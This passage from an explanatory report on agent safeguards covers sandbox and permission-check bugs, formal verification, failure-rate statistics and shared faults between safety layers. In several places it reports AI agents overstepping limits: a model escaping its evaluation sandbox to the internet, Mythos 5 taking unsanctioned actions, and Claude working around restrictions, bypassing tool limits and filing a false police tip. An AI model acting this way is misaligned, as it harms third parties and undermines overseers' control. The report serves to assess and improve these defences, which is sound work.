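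Checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the connection. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration, without other layers of protection. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Prompts should also give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the environment. If a description is wrong, the model may use it as a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

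Searching the records afterwards is less reliable. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but this review missed the set of runs containing the January incident. A second search began with about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. A separate check of the company's own sandboxes found more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

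### Bugs reported in coding agents

Code can also enforce a correct rule wrongly. A bug in the code that sets the sandbox boundaries for OpenAI's Codex could let the model define the limits meant to restrict it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Codex could treat a folder chosen by the model as the area where the agent was allowed to write, even if that folder was outside the user's project.

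OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025) lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and rates the severity as high. Every copy of those versions contained the same logic, so every developer who relied on their sandbox had the same vulnerability.

Claude Code had several bugs in the code that decides whether a command needs the user's approval. This code has to parse the command, which means working out from its text what it will do. If the parsing is wrong, the command may run without an approval prompt. Anthropic fixed such errors repeatedly within six months. The advisories are OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) from August, OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) from September, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) from December, and OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) from the following February.

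A likely reason for the repetition is that command languages offer many ways to write the same instruction. The checking code has to interpret each one exactly as the computer will, and correcting one misreading leaves any others in place.

Another Claude Code bug affected the limits on which folders the agent could use. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* explains that the code checked whether the text of a file's path began with the path of an allowed folder, instead of working out the file's actual location. Comparing refund amounts as text instead of as numbers is a similar mistake.

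Bugs can also produce wrong settings. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) described a flaw that let Claude Code enter a permissive mode without asking the user whether to trust a project. A user who checked the settings might have found the permissive mode, but only a code change could prevent the flaw from causing it again.

Outside researchers found at least some of these bugs and are credited in the advisories. Automatic updates deliver the corrections, but the old fault remains on any computer whose owner updates manually and hasn't yet done so. Zed, a code editor with an agent, also corrected a flaw in its permission checks in 2025. The number of advisories is not a good way to compare products, because a company that invites researchers to look for bugs and publishes the results will have more advisories than one that does neither. Products without any advisories may have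 had less scrutiny.

### What proof and testing found in Cedar

Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's gateway, has had unusually thorough checks. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that its developers wrote a short model of the engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, alongside the production code in Rust, which is about ten times as long.

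The developers proved that the model always follows Cedar's rules for combining permissions and prohibitions. Cedar also has a validator, a separate program that checks policies against a description of the data before anyone uses them. The developers proved that running a policy the validator has accepted will never cause a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.

The validator matters because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error while running. Suppose the shop permits refunds up to $500 but forbids all refunds to customers on a fraud list. If the policy's author misspells the fraud field's name, the prohibition causes an error, Cedar ignores it, and a customer on the list can get a refund. The validator would report the misspelling beforehand.

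The developers found four bugs in the validator while trying to prove that it worked. One would have kept the validator from ever finishing on certain inputs, and testing was unlikely to reveal it.

A proof about the model doesn't automatically apply to the production code. To check that the two agree, the developers use differential testing: they give both the same randomly generated policies and requests and compare the answers. The tests run every day for six hours per property and usually cover millions of inputs. A related method tests the production code directly for a desired property, such as being able to print a policy and read it back unchanged. Together, the two methods found 21 bugs.

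Some of the 21 bugs were in the model instead of the production code. In one case, the model rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and the developers removed the feature because it confused users more than it helped them. Differential testing reveals only disagreements, so it misses any mistake that both versions share, and a person still has to decide which answer is right when they differ.

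Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three appeared only with inputs that the random generator was very unlikely to produce. Three involved badly formed policies or data descriptions, which the generator did not systematically create. The other three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the nine bugs was in the operation that checks whether someone belongs to a group, which many permissions depend on.

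Cedar's developers searched for bugs much harder than most, published what they had missed, and corrected all of these bugs, so these numbers don't mean that Cedar is especially unreliable. A less carefully checked engine probably contains similar bugs that nobody has found. Even for Cedar, the proofs cover only the model, and the evidence about the code that customers run comes from testing.

### Where verified systems still failed

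Some developers go further and prove properties of the code that runs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems built this way in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each system coordinated several computers so that they could store shared data or act as one server, which programmers often get wrong.

The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could cause the tools to accept an incorrect program. The other two were in the specifications. In more than eight months of work, they found no bugs in the verified protocols, the central rules by which the computers coordinate. Established systems without such proofs have many bugs in their protocols, so the proofs seem to have been effective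 where they applied.

Most of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. One system relied on each network request arriving in a single piece, and its server crashed when only part of a request came first. Another relied on the network never losing or duplicating messages. The proofs were valid under these assumptions, but the assumptions did not hold on real networks.

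The shop could have a similar problem even with a perfectly verified policy engine. Suppose the payment tool takes amounts in cents, so the shop writes its $500 limit as 50,000. A later version of the tool takes dollars. The engine still correctly permits any amount up to 50,000, so the agent can now refund $50,000. A proof that the engine is correct would still hold, because it doesn't cover which unit the tool uses.

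Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how often verified software fails in general, but they suggest where to look for bugs. The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically amounted to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the code that the proofs assumed was correct. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. At the shop, a similar test would send a small refund through the gateway after every update to the payment tool and compare the amount requested with the amount paid.

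## What tests and operating history show about failure rates

Even after a long series of tests that finds no faults, the shop still needs to know how often its safeguards will fail. The gaps, wrong settings and bugs described so far all cause systematic failures, and IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to those. Ladkin calls this "a controversial subject" even among safety engineers.

### Whether a systematic failure can have a rate

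Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software safety should not be measured through random failures, as hardware safety is. Engineers can record how often copies of a hardware part break, but software failures come from the design. Khlaaf considers measuring software this way "technically infeasible" and also unhelpful, because it would not uncover the design problem. Khlaaf thinks AI models are even less suited to this approach because of their size, complexity and variable behavior.

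Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, agree that software fails because of design faults, but they think it can still have a failure rate. They describe a program as starting with a finite number of faults, which users meet "in a purely unpredictable fashion" because nobody knows when an input will trigger one. They consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers quantify the rest of the system's risk.

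The shop's text-comparison bug approves any refund from $1,000 to $4,999, because those amounts begin with a digit lower than 5. Suppose the shop receives 20 harmful requests a month, and 1 in 500 of them is for an amount in this range. The bug would then cause a failure about once every 25 months, on a date nobody could predict. If fraudsters started asking for $1,500, failures would become more frequent even though the code had not changed.

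A failure rate therefore describes a program together with a pattern of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that operating systems are much more reliable at some sites than at others. They add that engineers cannot use tests in one environment to calculate how reliable a program will be in another.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Khlaaf mainly criticizes a set of hardware techniques that examine parts one at a time and miss harms arising from the whole system. One of Khlaaf's own examples puts the likelihood of a language model producing harmful biased text between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf also recommends that developers define the operating conditions they designed a system for, which anyone must do before stating a failure rate. But a rate doesn't locate a fault. The shop's programmers could know that 1 in 500 harmful requests gets through without knowing that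 their code compares amounts as text.

Ashmore (2014), who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a team that does only what they require may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

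When engineers have no measured failure rate, they judge that careful development leaves few faults and infer that failures will be rare, as Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software. The argument from careful development supports the shop's refund rule much better than it supports the shop's reviewing model. Nobody can check the model by reading it, so evidence about it has to come mainly from running it.

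### Which part of a model's failure is random

Let x be one harmful action, including everything the reviewing model receives about it, and let θ(x) be the chance that the model misses x on a single run. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the average of θ(x) over all the demands, weighted by how often each one occurs:

pfd = Σ P(x) θ(x).

For a deterministic safeguard in a fixed state, θ(x) is either 0 or 1. Suppose 60% of the shop's harmful refund requests are for $500 or less. The refund rule misses all of those and stops the rest, so its pfd is 0.6 even though its answer to any given request never varies. For a reviewing model, θ(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reviews models that use a similar function to study whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

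Two reviewing models can both miss 5% of harmful actions on average but differ in which ones they miss. The unsteady model has a 5% chance of missing any given harmful action, while the steady model always misses the same 5% and catches the rest. The shop could try to improve either model by running it twice on each action and blocking the action if either run flags it. A harmful action then gets through only if both runs miss it. The table also includes a partly steady model, which has a 50% chance of missing each action in a particular tenth of harmful actions and always catches the others.

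| Reviewing model | Missed by one run | Missed by two runs | Missed by three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| Partly steady | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Steady | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If chance affects each run separately, two runs both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, this is

P(both runs miss) = pfd² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) measures how much the miss probability varies from one action to another. It is zero for the unsteady model, so only pfd² remains. For the steady model it is 0.0475, which cancels out the whole benefit of the second run.

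Some of a model's failures are therefore random in the everyday sense, because a second run on the same email might succeed. The rest depend on which email arrives, as a fixed rule's failures do. IEC 61508 classes both kinds as systematic, but repeating the review reduces only the first kind.

The shop can estimate how steady its model is with little extra work by rerunning only the harmful test cases the model missed. If it missed 10 of 200, the unsteady model should miss about 0.5 of those 10 on average in the rerun, while the steady model will miss all 10 again. Before adding a second run to every action, the shop should also count how many more legitimate refunds the second run would block.

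### Evidence from repeated runs

Most tests of AI agents report an average success rate, which does not distinguish tasks an agent always fails from tasks it sometimes fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore ran each task several times in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency, C.

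For the reviewing models, success means catching a harmful action. The unsteady model would score 0.81 and the steady model a perfect 1, although both miss 5%. High consistency is therefore not a sign of safety by itself. Combined with the pfd, though, it shows how much a second run would help, because the formulas rearrange to

P(both runs miss) = pfd − (1 − C)/4.

For the unsteady model, this gives 0.05 − 0.0475 = 0.0025, as in the table. The shop would need many runs of each case, because with only a few, a model looks more consistent than it is.

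Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose noticeably, but overall reliability, which includes measures such as robustness to rephrased instructions, improved only slightly. The tests covered agents carrying out tasks, not models reviewing other agents, and left out deliberate attacks, so the scores can't be used to predict how the shop's reviewing model will behave. They are still a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model will also be more reliable.

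An agent can also behave harmfully in some runs but not others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity challenge.

Developers can reduce variation in a model's answers by setting its temperature to zero. The temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Answers can still vary, and one known cause is that computers round the fractions they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Rabanser and colleagues cite 2025 work on this problem by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab.

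A server that handles many customers' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order when the mix of requests changes, which can slightly change the result. If two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Someone who knew the server's complete state could in principle predict the answer, but the shop can't observe that state, so the variation looks random to it.

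At temperature zero, this variation would mainly affect emails where the model's verdict is close. The setting also makes a second run less useful, because the model's output varies less between runs.

### What a series of clean tests can support

Suppose the shop draws n harmful actions at random from the range it cares about, and the safeguard stops all of them. If the true pfd were p, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the pfd is below p with 95% confidence, the shop needs enough tests to make this chance 5% or less:

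(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Claim about the pfd | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These figures apply only if there are no failures. After one failure, the shop would need about 4,700 tests in total, instead of 2,995, to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. It should choose the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the safeguard appear better than it is.

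A confidence of 95% means that if the pfd were 1 in 1,000 or worse, 2,995 tests in a row without a failure would occur no more than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the claim has a 95% probability of being true. To calculate that probability, the shop would also have to state how likely it considered different pfds before the tests.

The bound works for rules as well as models because the randomness comes from drawing the demands. For example, 1 in 500 harmful requests triggers the text-comparison bug, so 1,000 random tests would miss it about 13.5% of the time, and 2,995 would miss it about 0.25% of the time. A programmer might find the bug sooner by reading the code or testing $1,000 directly, but hand-picked tests can't be used in the formula.

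Each test also has to be a separate draw. Running one forged email 2,995 times would give a precise estimate of θ(x) for that email and almost no information about others. Having a language model rewrite 30 emails a hundred times each would reduce the problem, but the 3,000 versions could still share the weaknesses of the original 30.

The hardest part of testing an agent safeguard is usually collecting thousands of realistic harmful actions and deciding the right verdict for each. Computing time is rarely the main obstacle, since 2,995 checks of a refund rule take about five minutes at a tenth of a second each. But Anthropic had only 52 real cases when it tested Claude Code's reviewing model. Even if the model had caught all 52, the result would have supported only a probability of failure on demand below about 5.6%.

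### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries need failure rates so low that testing cannot establish them. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements this strict prompted their original paper.

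A system that meets this requirement exactly would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing once. Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take around 340,000 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test times for an even stricter case, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight:

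| Copies tested at once | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli write that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such a system. They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

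Littlewood and Strigini explain that fixing faults improves reliability more slowly over time because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are rarer, so they are harder to find and removing them helps less. In their example, the average time to the next failure rose by a factor of about 3.7 while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a correction is to run the corrected program for a long time without failures.

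Few agent safeguards need a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. The shop might accept one missed harmful action every four years. At 20 demands a month, that is one miss in 960, close to the failure rate that takes 2,995 clean tests to support. Butler and Finelli note that slow systems are much easier to test if each test is fast. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, even their strict requirement would take only 16 days to test. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A modest level may be enough for the shop, provided the tests resemble the demands its safeguards will meet.

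### Demands that search for a weakness

Fraudsters change a failed email and try again, and they reuse one that works, so their emails aren't a random sample from the shop's test set. Even with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the reviewing model would miss an enormous number of possible emails, and a fraudster needs to find only one of them.

The steady and unsteady models would fail differently under attack. A fraudster who sent the same email to the unsteady model 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. Resending a blocked email wouldn't work against the steady model, but once the fraudster found an email that it missed, that email would get through every time until the shop changed something. The original 5% would no longer describe the failure rate, because the fraudster would be sending only emails that the model misses.

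An agent can also search without malicious intent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four types of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that protected data, and bypassed the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the company classes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given.

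Even if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the reviewing model, an agent that makes three attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. The agent can also learn from each refusal, so the attempts are unlikely to be independent. Testing only the first attempt would miss both effects. A team could instead let the agent continue after each refusal and record whether any harmful action gets through before the task ends.

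These tests would still come from the agents and attackers the shop has today. Someone with more skill or a stronger model may find failures the tests missed, so a bound based on random tests shouldn't be used as a limit on what a determined attacker can achieve.

### When the agent's model changes

Replacing the agent's model can change the pfd of an unchanged safeguard. Suppose 40% of the old model's harmful refund requests are over $500. The refund rule stops those and misses the other 60%. If only 10% of the new model's harmful requests are over $500, the same rule misses 90%. The new model may also make more or fewer harmful requests, so the shop has to remeasure both the number of demands and the share that get through.

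Such changes can be large. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, while the other six models together did so in one of 79 runs. A clean record with an earlier model would have been poor evidence about Mythos 5. Newer models can also behave better, as two did in Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents. Both comparisons concern the agent conduct that creates demands on a safeguard, but neither measures the safeguard's pfd.

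Updates to the reviewing model need new tests too. An updated model may miss some emails that the old version caught, even if it halves the overall miss rate. The shop can rerun its existing cases to look for these new misses, but if developers have used those cases to improve the model, the shop also needs fresh ones.

### Failures that nobody notices

Tests usually show whether the safeguard worked, because someone has already labeled each case as harmful. In live operation, a harmful action that passes every check looks like an ordinary one. The shop's log might list 19 blocked actions and no known misses, but any unnoticed miss would be left out of both the failure count and the demand count.

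One of the cases in Anthropic's October disclosure went unnoticed for 72 days. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and falsely wrote that it might have information. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

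The instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, among other things, but they did not rule out submitting forms. This was a specification gap, though in written instructions to a model rather than in a rule enforced by code. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so one safeguard worked even though nobody at the police department knew about the incident. Anyone reviewing Anthropic's record in August would have counted the task as incident-free.

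Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in, which took even longer to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff came across the missing transcripts only in August, while assembling records for METR.

A large number of conversations is evidence that a safeguard works only if the safeguard was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes conversations that weren't filtered, on platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that this gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown issues of this kind exist, and it revised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

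The test bound can be adjusted for missed detections. If the shop notices a share d of its safeguard's failures, a clean record of n demands supports only

pfd < 3/(n × d).

With 2,995 demands and every failure noticed, this gives about 1 in 1,000. If the shop notices only one failure in ten, it gives about 1 in 100. The shop rarely knows d, the fraction of failures it notices. If it doesn't look for failures, d may be close to zero, and even a very long clean record would be almost no evidence of a low failure rate. If the shop usually takes 72 days to discover a wrongful refund, it shouldn't yet treat the last 72 days as clean.

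### When past use counts as evidence

IEC 61508 allows engineers to rely on a component's operating history under the name "proven in use". The component needs a clearly specified and restricted function. The records must cover the same configuration, used under the same or sufficiently similar conditions, and must show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required safety integrity level. A large number of sales or years on the market would not be enough.

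*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) sets out the assumptions that let engineers turn such a record into a failure rate. Outside influences must trigger the software's errors at random. The triggering process must be stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern doesn't change over time. After a failure, the system must restart and continue. Under these assumptions, failures follow a Poisson process, meaning that they happen independently and at a constant average rate. The paper treats systematic hardware failures the same way, as the result of faults that are always present but cause a failure only when triggered from outside.

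The mathematics also leaves out second failures from the same fault, because random use rarely triggers it. This is reasonable for an industrial controller that receives an unusual combination of sensor readings once in ten years, but not for a refund agent, because a fraudster who gets one forged email through will probably send it again.

The shop's refund rule could meet some of these conditions because its function is narrow and the shop can keep a record for each version of the rule, the gateway and their settings. A record from ordinary customers would support claims about ordinary mistakes, such as the agent misreading an amount, but not about fraud. The reviewing model would meet the conditions less easily because its function is broad and its supplier may update it every few months. Another shop's experience with the same model would help only if the two shops had similar agents,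 tools and attackers.

The shop can improve its record by planting harmful requests in its live system, using test orders that staff can reverse. It then knows how many demands there were and can check whether each refund went through, so it would notice a gateway left in log-only mode. However, planted requests cover only attacks staff have thought of. At 20 a week, the shop would also need nearly three years to reach 2,995 requests, and any change to the model in that time could force it to restart the count.

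## Faults shared by several layers

A wrongful refund has to get past both the shop's $500 rule and its reviewing model. Suppose the rule misses 60% of harmful refund requests and the model misses 5%. Both will miss 3% (60% × 5%) only if the model catches the requests that the rule misses as often as it catches the others. If the model misses more of the small requests because they resemble ordinary refunds, more than 3% will get through.

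A single fault can also defeat both layers at once, for example if both take the refund amount from the same faulty code. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail because of one shared cause. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes it from a common-mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. If a flood ruins a pump and a computer, the failure is common-cause but not common-mode, because the two fail in different ways. Ariane 5 had a common-mode failure, since its two identical guidance units had the same fault and failed in the same way.

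In the process industry, a layer of protection counts as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failures with any other layer the plant relies on (Rausand, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, lecture slides). By this test, the shop can't treat its rule and its model as independent until it has searched for shared causes.

### Shared parts in an agent's safeguards

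The table lists some likely shared causes at the shop.

| Shared part | Possible fault | Can it defeat the rule and the model together? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Staff wrongly believe that the payment provider rejects duplicate refunds, so neither safeguard looks for them | Yes |
| Parser, the code that extracts the amount | It reads "1.000", a European way of writing one thousand, as 1 | Yes, if both use its output |
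| Identity service | It confirms a fraudster as a genuine customer | Yes, if both rely on it |
| Configuration file | A copy from the test system puts both safeguards in log-only mode | Yes |
| Base model | One language model runs the agent and reviews its actions, with the same blind spots in both jobs | Usually not, but it links the reviewer to the agent |
| Administrator account | An intruder with the password switches off both safeguards | Yes |

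The shared base model is the only cause in the table that usually doesn't affect the rule, though it is probably the one people think of first. It could still affect the rule if the same model had translated the shop's policy into code. The other causes can make a rule-based safeguard and a model-based one fail together, even though the two make decisions in completely different ways.

The shop can remove some of these links with little effort. It could have the rule read the amount from the final payment request while the model reads the customer's original email, and it could keep the two safeguards' settings under separate accounts.

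A misunderstood requirement is harder to deal with, and keeping the developers of the two safeguards apart may make the problem worse. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately written software in several of its flight control systems, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defense against mistaken requirements.

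### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run together, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference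 program.

The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

To test independence, the researchers used each version's own failure rate to calculate P₀, the chance that no version fails on an input, and P₁, the chance that exactly one does. If the versions fail independently, the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail is

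1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁).

If the versions had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight versions failed together. Their count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

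About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles that indicate that three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these two examples to gaps in the programmers' understanding, not to the specification. Each shared fault they had analyzed affected versions from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain these faults.

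Voting still greatly reduced the failure rate. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, however, their individual failure rates would have given groups of three a rate of only about 0.000001. The actual rate was more than thirty times as high. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

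### Objections to the experiment

Avižienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph criticized the experiment. They argued that the students in the experiment had not followed a prescribed development method, that 200 tests were too few and that the program was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to their own work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where identical faults had been rare.

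Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry check, because the students had already tested their programs. The students' versions failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with available failure rates. The UCLA team had counted identical faults, but its published papers contained no statistical test of whether failures coincided. Different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

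The best reply was another experiment, in which a NASA-led team that included Kelly analyzed 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics preferred. The team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The objection about size is fair, but it applies to the UCLA programs too. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that engineers should not calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

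### Repeats with AI-written programs

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests.

On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' models.

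Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Voting was very effective against mistakes that only one program made, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared, because the two faulty programs would outvote the correct one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the proportion fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs were also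 more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. The researchers left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary programming.

The shop could make the same mistake by asking one language model to write the refund rule twice, in different words, and treating the results as two safeguards. Using two models would help somewhat, but both would work from the same statement of what the shop wants.

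### Difficulty that varies between inputs

Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, even if the teams don't copy from each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this with probabilities in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (1985). In their model, θ(x) is the chance of failure on input x for a program drawn at random from all those the development process might produce.

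Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an invented system that has only five possible demands:

| Demand | How often it occurs | Chance that a random version fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A random version fails on 0.58% of demands. Multiplying that by itself suggests that two versions fail together on about 0.003% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times as high. If the first version fails, the demand was probably number 3 or 4, which the second version is also likely to get wrong. In general,

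P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E[θ] is the average of θ(x) over the demands and Var(θ) is its variance. The formula for running one reviewing model twice has the same form. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in practice.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that both fail is then

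P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if each method tends to succeed where the other fails, in which case the pair fails less often than it would if the methods failed independently. Using different methods does not guarantee a negative covariance, because the same demands can be hard for two very different methods.

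The formula also applies to the shop's rule and its reviewing model. As before, the rule misses only the 60% of harmful refund requests that are for $500 or less. The table compares three possible models that all miss 5% of harmful requests overall.

| Reviewing model | Misses among requests up to $500 | Misses among larger requests | Covariance | Missed by both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
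| Weaker on small refunds | 8% | 0.5% | +0.018 | 4.8% |
| Equally good on both | 5% | 5% | 0 | 3% |
| Stronger on small refunds | 3% | 8% | −0.012 | 1.8% |

The third model works best with the rule, although all three would score the same on an overall test. The shop should therefore tune its model mainly on refunds of $500 or less, where the rule doesn't help. Fraudsters who learn the limit can remove part of the benefit by keeping every request below it. The rule then stops nothing, and the third model misses 3% of their requests.

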